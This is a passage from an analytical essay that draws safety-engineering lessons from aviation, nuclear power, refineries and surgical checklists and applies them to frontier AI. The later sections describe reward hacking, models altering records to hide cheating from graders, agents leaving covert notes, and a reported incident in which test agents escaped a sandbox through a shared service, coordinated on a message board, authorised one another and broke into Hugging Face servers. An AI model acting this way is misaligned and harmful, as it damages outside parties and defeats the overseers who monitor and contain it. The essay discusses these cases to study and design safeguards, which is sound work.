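Aviation has the most convincing record, because airlines make millions of flights a year and have improved for decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that passengers' risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement.

Progress has continued, but more slowly. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. The year 2025 was worse than average, with eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board, but two crashes accounted for more than three-quarters of the deaths. A single year is weak evidence of a trend because the crash of one large aircraft can change the total so much.

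Better engines explain part of the long improvement. Jet engines fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced. American rules generally allow airlines to fly a twin-engined aircraft up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport only if engines of that type shut down in flight no more than once in 50,000 hours. At that rate, if one engine stops and failures are independent, the chance that the other will fail during a three-hour diversion is 3/50,000, or 0.006%.

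Airlines also changed how crews work together. In December 1978 the crew of a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while they dealt with a landing-gear problem. The captain didn't act in time on his colleagues' remarks about fuel, and the plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Airlines then developed "crew resource management", training in which captains practise asking for information and junior crew practise speaking up. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Crews liked it, learned from it and generally behaved better afterwards, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had reduced accidents.

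Confidential reporting in US aviation grew out of a warning that didn't reach the pilots who needed it. In 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 on board, after the crew misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't hear about it. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, never handles the original reports of ordinary mistakes.

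No one has convincingly divided the credit among these changes, which overlapped with better navigation, ground-proximity alarms and weather forecasts. In *Safety-III*, Leveson attributes aviation's success to a whole system in which design, training, reporting and regulation reinforce each other, so she thinks it is a mistake to copy just one piece, such as checklists or accident investigation. Her explanation fits the record well, but it is hard to test because so many improvements overlapped.

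Comparisons between airlines have a similar problem. In 2025, airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audit may help, but airlines that pass it may also have newer aircraft, more money and stricter regulators. IATA also runs the audit, so it has an interest in the result. Learning is incomplete even in this industry, as IATA found that investigators had completed only 63% of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023.

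### American nuclear power after 1979

After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies realised that a bad accident at one plant could close all the others. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watches people work and grades the plant. The public doesn't see the grades, but the heads of the other companies do, and a good grade lowers the plant's insurance premium.

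INPO can't close a plant, so it relies on peer pressure and on the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had complained about the plant for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO's president, Zack Pate, took his criticism to the owner's board, and senior executives left in 1988.

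The average US nuclear plant had almost 2.5 significant events in 1985 and 0.1 in 2007, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. Significant events are those with serious safety implications, such as damaged safety equipment or a shutdown with complications. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from over 500 a year to about 50. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that significant events had stayed close to zero for more than 25 years.

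The two organisations explain this differently. The NRC credits changes such as resident inspectors at every plant and immediate reporting of serious events, and its fact sheet doesn't mention INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that Pate and INPO's then chief executive told a government commission in 2010 that self-regulation had transformed the industry. Both organisations worked with every American plant, so no group of plants had one without the other.

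Financial incentives may also have made reactors safer. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner has a reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. About half of American reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies that could keep more of the profit. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that changed hands with those that didn't, and found that safety improved after the sales. But Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in this kind of research and found a much smaller and less significant effect. Profit encourages safety only where an unsafe plant also produces less electricity, so it gives owners less reason to pay for protection against rare floods, such as a higher sea wall.

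Near misses show more directly whether meltdowns have become less likely. Analysts take each near miss, estimate the chance that it would have damaged the reactor core, and calculate

core-damage frequency ≈ sum of those chances ÷ reactor-years of operation

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, estimated that the frequency of core damage at American plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below one in 10,000 reactor-years. They based the estimate on the number of near misses and the chance that each would have damaged the core. For example, 20 near misses in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of core damage, would give a frequency of 0.02/1,000, or one in 50,000 reactor-years.

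This is better evidence than the fall in shutdowns, because it gives more weight to more dangerous events. But it depends on computer models of each plant, and according to the paper, the NRC's models did not include 30% of the notable near misses in America between 2000 and 2010. The method may also understate extreme events that no plant has yet come close to.

A plant can also have good indicators while a serious danger develops. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had corroded a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the pressure. The NRC's routine performance indicators for the plant had shown no sign of the problem.

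### Did the worst nuclear accidents become less severe?

The American figures mostly cover small events. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) asked whether the record on the worst accidents had improved too. They collected 175 accidents worldwide and estimated the cost of each, including property damage, clean-up, evacuation and deaths.

"Of Disasters and Dragon Kings", a statistical study of nuclear accidents, found that accidents costing more than $20 million have become rarer since the 1970s. The rate dropped markedly after Chernobyl in 1986, then levelled off at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one accident a year worldwide. The median cost fell to less than a third of its earlier level after Three Mile Island, but costs became much more unequal. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents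 combined.

Since 1980, the chance that an accident costs more than x has been roughly proportional to

x^(−0.55)

so an accident ten times as expensive is only about 3.5 times as rare. When the exponent's size is below 1, the mathematical average is infinite. In practice the damage has some limit, but the average loss depends almost entirely on where that limit lies.

Wheatley and colleagues also found that the largest accidents were even larger than this pattern would predict. They call these events "dragon kings" and suggest that beyond a certain point, one failure sets off others until nobody can control the accident. The evidence for this is thin, since the test of radiation releases in a 2015 draft of the paper used 15 accidents, four of which formed the extreme group.

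The draft says that reforms suppressed moderate accidents while extreme ones became more frequent. The first claim is better supported than the second. Suppose an industry has 100 moderate accidents and one extreme one in a decade. If reforms cut the moderate accidents to ten but don't prevent the extreme one, the share of accidents that are extreme rises from 1% to 9%, even though extreme accidents are no more common. The draft also suggests that companies may have started to report more small events, which would lower the median even if safety hadn't changed.

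Chernobyl and Fukushima dominate the result, and neither happened in the United States, where the response to Three Mile Island was strongest. The worldwide pattern therefore doesn't show that American reforms failed, let alone that they made extreme accidents worse. However, a decline in ordinary accidents gave no assurance against one as severe as Fukushima.

Ayoub and Sornette (2022) later studied a larger set of near misses and again found a separate group of extreme events. They attribute 95% of the risk to causes outside the plant. This may explain how plants could improve their daily work so much without removing the worst danger, since better maintenance and training do little to protect a plant from a tsunami.

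Rose and Sweeting (2016) were more pessimistic, estimating one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years and finding little or no sign that the industry had learned from earlier accidents. But with so few meltdowns in the data, even a large improvement could go undetected. The near-miss study found clear learning because it covered many more events. It shares two authors with the dragon-kings paper.

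### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

Companies often judge their safety by counting injuries, which are common enough to compare from year to year. In 2004 BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, had the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the industry average. On 23 March 2005 operators restarting part of the refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid poured out of an old vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

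Safer design and siting would have helped. BP had considered replacing the vent stack with a flare, which would have burned the escaping vapour, but had not done so. The people who died were in or near temporary office trailers that BP had allowed close to the stack, although their work didn't require them to be there. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken a falling injury rate for good control of major hazards.

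Five years later the same contrast appeared offshore. On 20 April 2010, company executives were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. That night oil and gas burst from the well. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal the well, failed, according to the US Chemical Safety Board. Explosions killed 11 people and seriously injured 17. Nearly five million barrels of oil had spilled by the time engineers capped the well in July, according to MIT Sloan (2024). The rig's owner, Transocean, later called 2010 its best year for safety, based on its injury statistics, and paid its executives safety bonuses.

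Injury counts are a weak guide to the risk of an explosion because most injuries have different causes. Suppose a plant has 20 injuries a year, nearly all of them falls, cuts and strains, and a one-in-500 chance each year of an explosion. Better boots and handrails could halve the injuries without changing the chance of an explosion. Rewarding low counts makes them an even worse guide. Leveson describes schemes that rewarded groups with few accidents, after which people reported fewer incidents while serious accidents increased.

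Companies can instead count events that can precede a major accident, such as leaks, overdue inspections of safety equipment and times when a last line of defence was triggered. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for doing this at refineries and chemical plants.

Leveson goes further and cites both disasters as evidence that organisations can follow high-reliability principles "religiously" and still have terrible accidents. This seems unfair, because investigators criticised BP for neglecting two of the main principles, which are to look for small signs of failure and to listen to the people who understand the equipment.

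### Does a better safety climate prevent accidents?

Researchers measure "safety climate" by asking workers whether, for example, managers would stop an unsafe job. In 2006, Sharon Clarke combined the results of earlier studies and found that workplaces with a better climate had somewhat fewer accidents. The correlation was about 0.22 in size, so differences in climate accounted for only about 5% of the variation in accidents (0.22 squared is about 0.05).

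Safety climate may also be partly a result of accidents. Someone who has just seen a colleague hurt will probably rate the company's safety lower. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries.

A correlation of this size can still matter, because a small reduction in risk across thousands of workers prevents many injuries. But nearly all the evidence concerns ordinary injuries, so it has the same weakness as BP's statistics. It would be more useful to know whether climate predicts leaks or failed safety equipment. A 2014 study of American nuclear plants by Stephanie Morrow and colleagues partly addressed this question. It found that plants with better survey scores tended to do better on some of the regulator's measures.

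### Surgical checklists

Surgery allows a better test because hospitals perform enough operations to count deaths directly. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world. The operating team stops at three points to confirm, for instance, who the patient is, where to operate and that no sponge is left inside. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%.

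The province of Ontario then told all its hospitals to use such checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before the change with a similar number afterwards, at 101 hospitals. The death rate within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could easily explain, and complications hardly changed.

One explanation is that the original result was too optimistic. Haynes and colleagues had no separate group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements may have contributed, and staff who knew researchers were watching may have taken more care. Another is that Ontario's hospitals already did much of what the checklist required. A third is that teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist calls for. Ontario's hospitals reported almost complete use, but those reports don't show how carefully teams went through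 the list.

Later evidence supports the view that the way the checklist is introduced affects how well it works. In a Norwegian trial published in 2015, hospital departments received training and started using the checklist at different, randomly chosen times. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations, although the fall in deaths was too small to be conclusive. Requiring everyone to adopt a good practice may therefore achieve much less than the practice did among people who had prepared for it.

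Ontario's result also leaves open the possibility that the checklist helped. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers could not rule out a reduction of up to 20% in the odds of death. More than 200,000 operations and 1,400 deaths were too few to distinguish a modest benefit from none. A modest benefit would be even harder to detect in studies of meltdowns or submarine losses, because researchers have only a handful of events to study.

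### The preparedness paradox

When prevention works, nothing happens, so people may conclude that the danger was never serious. This is called the preparedness paradox. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and many people decided that the money had been wasted. They may have been partly right, since countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. But those countries benefited from software that others had already corrected.

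The paradox is dangerous because a quiet period can weaken the protection that produced it, as the Navy's reviewers found in the 1980s.

It can also become an excuse. Anyone who sells a useless precaution can point to the absence of disasters and say that it worked. Quiet years are evidence for a precaution only if there would probably have been a disaster without it. Suppose that disasters used to happen once every 50 years on average, and that someone gives even odds that a new programme prevents them completely rather than doing nothing. A useless programme would still have an 82% chance of ten quiet years. After those ten years, the probability that the programme works should rise from 50% only to

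1 / (1 + 0.82) ≈ 55%

### What a small number of disasters can show

How much a clean record proves depends mainly on how common disasters were before. If they happen independently, once every T years on average, a useless programme will have t quiet years with probability e^(−t/T):

| Disasters before the programme | Chance of 20 quiet years if it does nothing | Chance of 50 quiet years if it does nothing |
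|---|---|---|
| One every 3 years | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| One every 6 years | 4% | 0.02% |
| One every 50 years | 67% | 37% |
| One every 500 years | 96% | 90% |

A long period without disasters can show that safety has improved if disasters used to be frequent. It can't show which change was responsible, because new machines, rules and managers usually arrive together. If disasters were already rare, even fifty years without one is weak evidence of improvement. The table also assumes that the old rate is known, but in practice people estimate it from a few events. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues count five reactors with core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years, which leaves the true frequency uncertain across a tenfold range.

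Researchers can learn more by studying the events that precede disasters and the near misses in which disaster was avoided. The tsunami that destroyed three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi also flooded the nearby Fukushima Daini plant. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and its staff skilfully used it to keep the reactors under control. A count of meltdowns would leave Daini out, but analysing it as a near miss shows engineers a weakness they can fix, which is that the plant depended on one power line.

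A few disasters can be enough to refute a claim of extreme safety, even though a few decades without one wouldn't confirm it. If the chance of core damage had been one in 100,000 per reactor-year, the industry should have had 0.15 such accidents on average in 15,000 reactor-years. It had three, even counting the three reactors at Fukushima as a single accident. At that rate, the chance of at least three would have been about one in 2,000. That rules out the figure as an average for all the reactors the world has operated, but not for a particular modern plant, which may be much safer than average.

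## Which design principles carry over to AI systems?

Engineers designed submarines, airliners and reactors part by part, and could study them for decades while making them safer. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have neither advantage. NASA and Boeing drifted away from safe practice despite having mature procedures, as Barkett and colleagues point out, whereas none of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old, and their systems are harder to understand. Some safe design principles work even on a machine that nobody understands, but others depend on knowledge that AI developers don't have.

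### How AI differs from a reactor or an aircraft

The designer of a relief valve chooses the pressure at which it opens, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from training. Developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well, and the model can learn behaviour that nobody intended. When OpenAI reviewed its training records in 2026, it found a case of what researchers call reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original and copied it. The high score it received made similar cheating more likely in future.

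Developers also can't work out from the weights what a model will do in a new situation. A bridge designer can calculate the load that would break a cable, and so can choose a cable six times as strong as the bridge needs. Nobody can calculate how much persuasion would make a model break its rules, so a safety factor of six has no clear meaning here. The elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues measured are a partial substitute, but only for kinds of failure that someone has thought to test.

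Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a prompt that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others too. Two pumps from one factory, by contrast, wear at different rates. However, the developer can correct all the copies on its own servers at once, which the owners of 100 reactors cannot do.

A model may also search for a way round safeguards that block its task, whereas a tsunami doesn't search for the lowest part of a sea wall. OpenAI found that some models had tried to erase or alter records of their work so that an automatic grader wouldn't notice their cheating, although the attempts didn't affect the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors use. This behaviour weakens the case for multiplying the failure rates of safeguards to estimate how often they will all fail at once. Three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time at random will rarely fail together, but an agent that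 can keep trying may find the weak 1% in each.

### Removing the hazard

Kletz's principle that "what you don't have, can't leak" has a close counterpart in AI. Developers usually train a model on a huge amount of text, including some that could help a person make a biological weapon, and then train it to refuse dangerous requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing the dangerous text before training instead. They focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A few hundred steps of retraining are usually enough to undo a safeguard added at the end of training, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

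The researchers filtered the text in two stages. A simple program checked each document against a list of technical terms and kept any with fewer than two matches, about 92% of the documents in the main stage of training. A small AI classifier then judged the rest. This took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word list had caught. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered text.

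Researchers measured dangerous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of harmless questions about related biology. Models trained on filtered data did much worse on this test and no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted retraining on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Safeguards added after training failed after less than a tenth as much retraining.

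But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Similarly, a chemical plant that keeps no stock of a poison is still at risk if a lorry can deliver some. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped prevent models from using dangerous information in the prompt. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with information in the prompt.

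The models in the experiment were also weak: even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the biology test, where guessing would score 25%. A much more capable model might be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains. Filtering also suits some hazards better than others. A developer can drop most of virology from a general assistant without making it much less useful, but a developer who wants a model to write secure software can hardly remove everything about how software fails. Filtering also cannot remove a habit such as reward hacking, which a model can learn from the scoring itself.

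The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues proposed a more radical change in 2025. Their "Scientist AI", one of the techniques that Dung and Mai compared, would form theories to explain data and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true, without planning or acting. It could also serve as a guard for other systems by estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

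Replacing AI agents with a Scientist AI is what chemical engineers call substitution, which works best when the safer material does the same job. Carbon dioxide controls the acidity of water as well as sulphuric acid does, but many customers want an AI system because it acts for them, which a Scientist AI would not do. Someone could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a simple program carry out the answer. The proposal is therefore more convincing for research and for guarding other systems than as a replacement for agents, and developers would still need ways to make agents safe.

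### Limiting access and stopping safely

Least privilege carries over well because it doesn't depend on knowing how a model works. If an agent can read invoices but has no means of paying them, no bug, trick by an outsider or strange behaviour learned in training can make it pay a false one. An agent can also work on a copy of a file, or draft an email for a person to send, so that somebody can undo or stop a mistake.

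People who have to approve every step soon tire of it and approve things without reading them. OpenAI therefore offers a mode for its coding agent, Codex, in which another model reviews any action that needs extra permissions. The reviewer can block a risky action or refer it to the user. This lets users save their attention for the cases that need it, but the reviewer is also a language model and may miss the same problems as the agent.

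Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents than to an invoice program. People use agents for jobs whose steps they can't list in advance, so they don't know which permissions the agent will need. The easiest solution is to grant too many. An agent's access can also grow through a series of small changes that each seem acceptable, as MCAS's control over the Boeing 737 MAX's tail did.

Fail-safes are harder to transfer, because they need a safe state to fall back on. A chatbot usually has one, since it can decline to answer, but an agent in the middle of a task may not. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If someone stops it halfway, neither database is complete. The English chemical reactor that froze its controls at the wrong moment had the same problem.

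Database engineers have a partial solution, called a transaction, in which the system makes either all of a set of changes or none of them. An agent could likewise prepare the whole new database, leave the old one alone and switch over only at the end. Stopping it would then be safe at almost any time. But nobody can take back an email that someone has read, and a payment may be hard to recover. Designers can let an agent take reversible actions freely and require approval just before each irreversible one, which is also a natural place to stop. They have to decide which actions are reversible before the agent starts, since there may be no time in an emergency.

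### Small trusted components around an untrusted model

Bloomfield and Rushby advise surrounding a model with simpler safeguards, which is easiest when a simple program can measure the danger. Suppose a model decides how much chlorine to add to a town's water. A few lines of code can reject any dose above a fixed limit, and engineers need to understand only those lines to know that the model can't poison the town with chlorine. The advice is harder to follow when the danger is that a model will mislead a customer, because a few lines of code can't check for that.

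The guard itself also has to work. By the rule of three, a million tests without a failure would show only that it fails on fewer than three in a million inputs, and only if attackers choose inputs like those in the tests. Formal verification avoids this limit by using a mathematical proof, checkable by computer, that a program has a certain property for every input within a stated range. Until recently, such proofs took so much work that few projects used them. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

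AI has made formal proofs about software much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs that use the libraries, with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of computer. Within those limits, the programs will finish without a crash or a memory error.

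Developers can use a model they don't fully trust to strengthen the conventional software around it, because a proof checker can verify a proof regardless of who wrote it. But a proof covers only a formal model of the program and the property someone chose to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that choosing the right properties and assumptions has become the main difficulty. Their company sells this kind of work, but the loss of the Mars Polar Lander supports their claim, since its software met the written requirements. A program proven never to crash can still give a stranger an administrator's powers. To rule that out, someone has to specify who should have which powers. Such rules are feasible to write for a network gateway, but not for everything a language model might do.

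### Finding hazards with STPA

STPA, a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's theory of accidents, is one way to decide which guards a system needs. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a realistic hypothetical case in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The agent can browse the web and work on code that contains trade secrets. Other models check its output, a human auditor inspects anything suspicious, and a "blue team" of staff runs the safeguards and can shut the agent down.

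STPA has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius concentrated on the loss of intellectual property, and on the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who can give commands to whom and what information comes back.
3. They ask how each command could become dangerous.
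4. They work out why that might happen, and turn each reason into a safety requirement.

One control loop in this system runs between the blue team and the agent. The monitors tell the team what the agent is doing, and the team can respond by shutting it down. The third step gives four ways for that command to go wrong:

| Problem with the command | What it means here |
|---|---|
| Missing | The team doesn't shut the agent down while it is sending out data |
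| Given when it shouldn't be | The team shuts the agent down although no data has leaked |
| Wrong time | The team detects an attempt to send out data but delays the shutdown |
| Wrong duration | The team keeps the agent shut down long after fixing the problem |

Mylius then asked why a team that had detected an attempt would delay stopping the agent. In one scenario, the company is racing to finish important research. The team misjudges the danger and believes it can let the agent complete the job under closer watch. Managers underestimate the harm from a leak compared with that from a delay, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the head of research. The data gets out even though every component works as designed. One remedy would be to let the blue team stop the agent without anyone's permission, much as any sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing.

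Other researchers had sketched a safety case for the same system, and Mylius's analysis identified several dangers that the sketch hadn't made explicit. The agent might persuade the human auditor that its work was harmless. The command that wipes the agent's memory between tasks might fail, and nobody would know because nothing checks the result. The agent might also leave itself notes through small changes to files it had permission to edit.

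The comparison is a little unfair, because the sketch was never meant to be complete. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same problems, and no second team tried to find them without STPA. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, which is some evidence that the method doesn't take too much work. STPA also suits AI because it examines the system around the model, so analysts can use it without knowing what happens inside the model, although they can only examine the connections they thought to include in their diagram.

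### The Hugging Face incident

Ten months after Mylius's analysis, agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were being tested on finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from its GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents went looking for the answers instead of solving the tasks.

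Between 11 and 13 July 2026 they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and similar credentials, some internal data, and four private collections of code. They also misused accounts or applications belonging to customers of other companies and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

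Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. It reported the break-in to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most that the models could do, so containing the models depended largely on the isolated environment. That environment relied on a shared internal service for software packages. The service had internet access, and many tests used the same login for it. A service that agents can reach should have as little access as the agents themselves, or they can use it to get around their restrictions. OpenAI concluded that security controls have to be independent of each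 other and that nobody should assume any one of them is fully robust.

The agents were also meant to work separately, but they used the shared service to leave each other messages. These messages resembled the notes in permitted files that Mylius had described, except that they were also for other agents. The agents divided up the work and passed on what they found, so many agents could use a discovery made by one of them.

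The agents' messages also undermined separation of duties. One agent recognised that running its code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Approval from another copy of the same model is even weaker protection than approval from a colleague with the same training.

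Some agents read the messages and refused to take part, one because the activity was "clearly unethical". Their refusal didn't protect Hugging Face, because an attack needs only a few willing participants. If 500 agents read an invitation to break in and each independently has a 99% chance of declining, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Many mostly well-behaved copies are useful when several must agree before anything happens, but not when any one of them can act alone.

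The test also gave the agents no good way to give up. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join in. Many agents had already found the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they got it, so they carried on attacking for no gain in score.

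People missed several chances to stop the agents. An OpenAI team saw messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the test and its improvised message board, but those on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response still didn't realise how significant the messages were. This delay is the dangerous command in Mylius's table, a shutdown that comes too late, although OpenAI attributes the delay to poor communication and unclear procedures, and its account does not mention commercial pressure.

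Monitoring might have made up for some of this. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it reached this conclusion. It also found that its normal instructions and software for customers can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. This result is encouraging for ordinary use, but it comes from experiments on a type of incident that had already happened.

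OpenAI has since changed both the design and the organisation:

- Risky code must run inside separate virtual computers, with two independent layers of network controls around them.
- Monitors must read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.
- Training now rewards models for recognising a broken or impossible task and then stopping or asking for help.
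- Staff have clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve a restart.

For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as NASA was supposed to do before the *Challenger* launch. OpenAI also paused some of its training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

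Most of these measures are old principles that OpenAI had applied to its products but not fully to its research. The incident therefore suggests that a company can know these principles and still leave gaps, and that capable agents will find gaps that once seemed unimportant. It is poor evidence that the principles themselves fail when applied to AI.

### Can engineers make something safe without a specification?

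Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that borrowing from engineering misses a deeper problem. From 2015 to 2021 he worked as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built equipment that had to work in extreme conditions, such as guidance systems for nuclear missiles. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he writes that those engineers relied on knowing exactly what a device should do and in what surroundings, and on understanding it well enough to predict its performance from its parts. They also tested whether measurements matched the predictions, not just whether the device passed.

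His objection concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, start a company and run it for years without help. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for Amazon in 1994, when even he didn't know it would one day rent out computing power. An AI that could do the same job would be valuable because it would think of things its makers hadn't. They couldn't write down in advance what it should do each day, or check its decisions as fast as it made them.

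One reader of the essay replies that a specification can list what a system must not do, citing STPA, which starts from unwanted outcomes and doesn't need a full description of correct behaviour. Otis's brake similarly stopped the platform from falling without specifying where it should go. Byrnes answers that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey even a simple prohibition such as "don't break the law". A clever system that obeys only the letter of its rules will find loopholes, while one that understands and accepts their spirit doesn't need the long list.

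His answer is strong against rules that the AI itself has to follow, but it doesn't apply to every prohibition. A gateway that blocks an agent's internet access doesn't depend on the agent accepting the rule. Engineers can specify, test and sometimes prove the gateway's behaviour, although the Hugging Face incident showed how easily they can overlook another route. But an AI that runs a company needs the internet, money and staff, so its owner would have to remove many of the barriers that were easiest to specify.

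Another reader suggests making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks first. Byrnes distinguishes reliability from robustness, which is the ability to cope with new conditions. A car may work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but fail at high speed in cold rain. He thinks language models can be reliable in familiar situations, but that all of them still go wrong when someone finds a strange enough prompt. Narrow reliability is still useful for the many systems that will only face familiar conditions, such as a model that only sorts documents and has no other access.

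Byrnes regards engineering standards as the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time in a new situation, but he says he doesn't know how to meet them for AGI. He and the engineers he criticises therefore disagree less about the standards than about whether present methods come close to meeting them. For very autonomous systems, he has the better case, because nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its parts.

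### What if there is no second attempt?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that people will have to get a superhuman AI right on the first critical try. Engineers learned to build safe boilers and aircraft by investigating a long series of accidents. But if an AI took control from humans and kept it, nobody could correct the design afterwards.

Engineers have sometimes had to get a system right the first time. The US Air Force turned to system safety because it couldn't wait for a first accident with a nuclear weapon. Byrnes gives the example of the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. His former colleagues could test their equipment for heat, vibration and radiation, but not in the Sun's atmosphere itself, and it worked the first time. These cases are only a partial guide to AI, because the engineers understood their machines very well, and the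 missile engineers could also learn from the Atlas F accidents, which set off no nuclear explosion.

The more direct reply is that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems while the harm is still limited. Byrnes compares this to checking whether a large nuclear bomb would set fire to the atmosphere by testing a bomb a tenth of the size, then two-tenths, and so on. Each safe test is little evidence about the next size up if the danger begins suddenly at some unknown size. An AI with real power over the world would also be in a situation that no safe test could reproduce.

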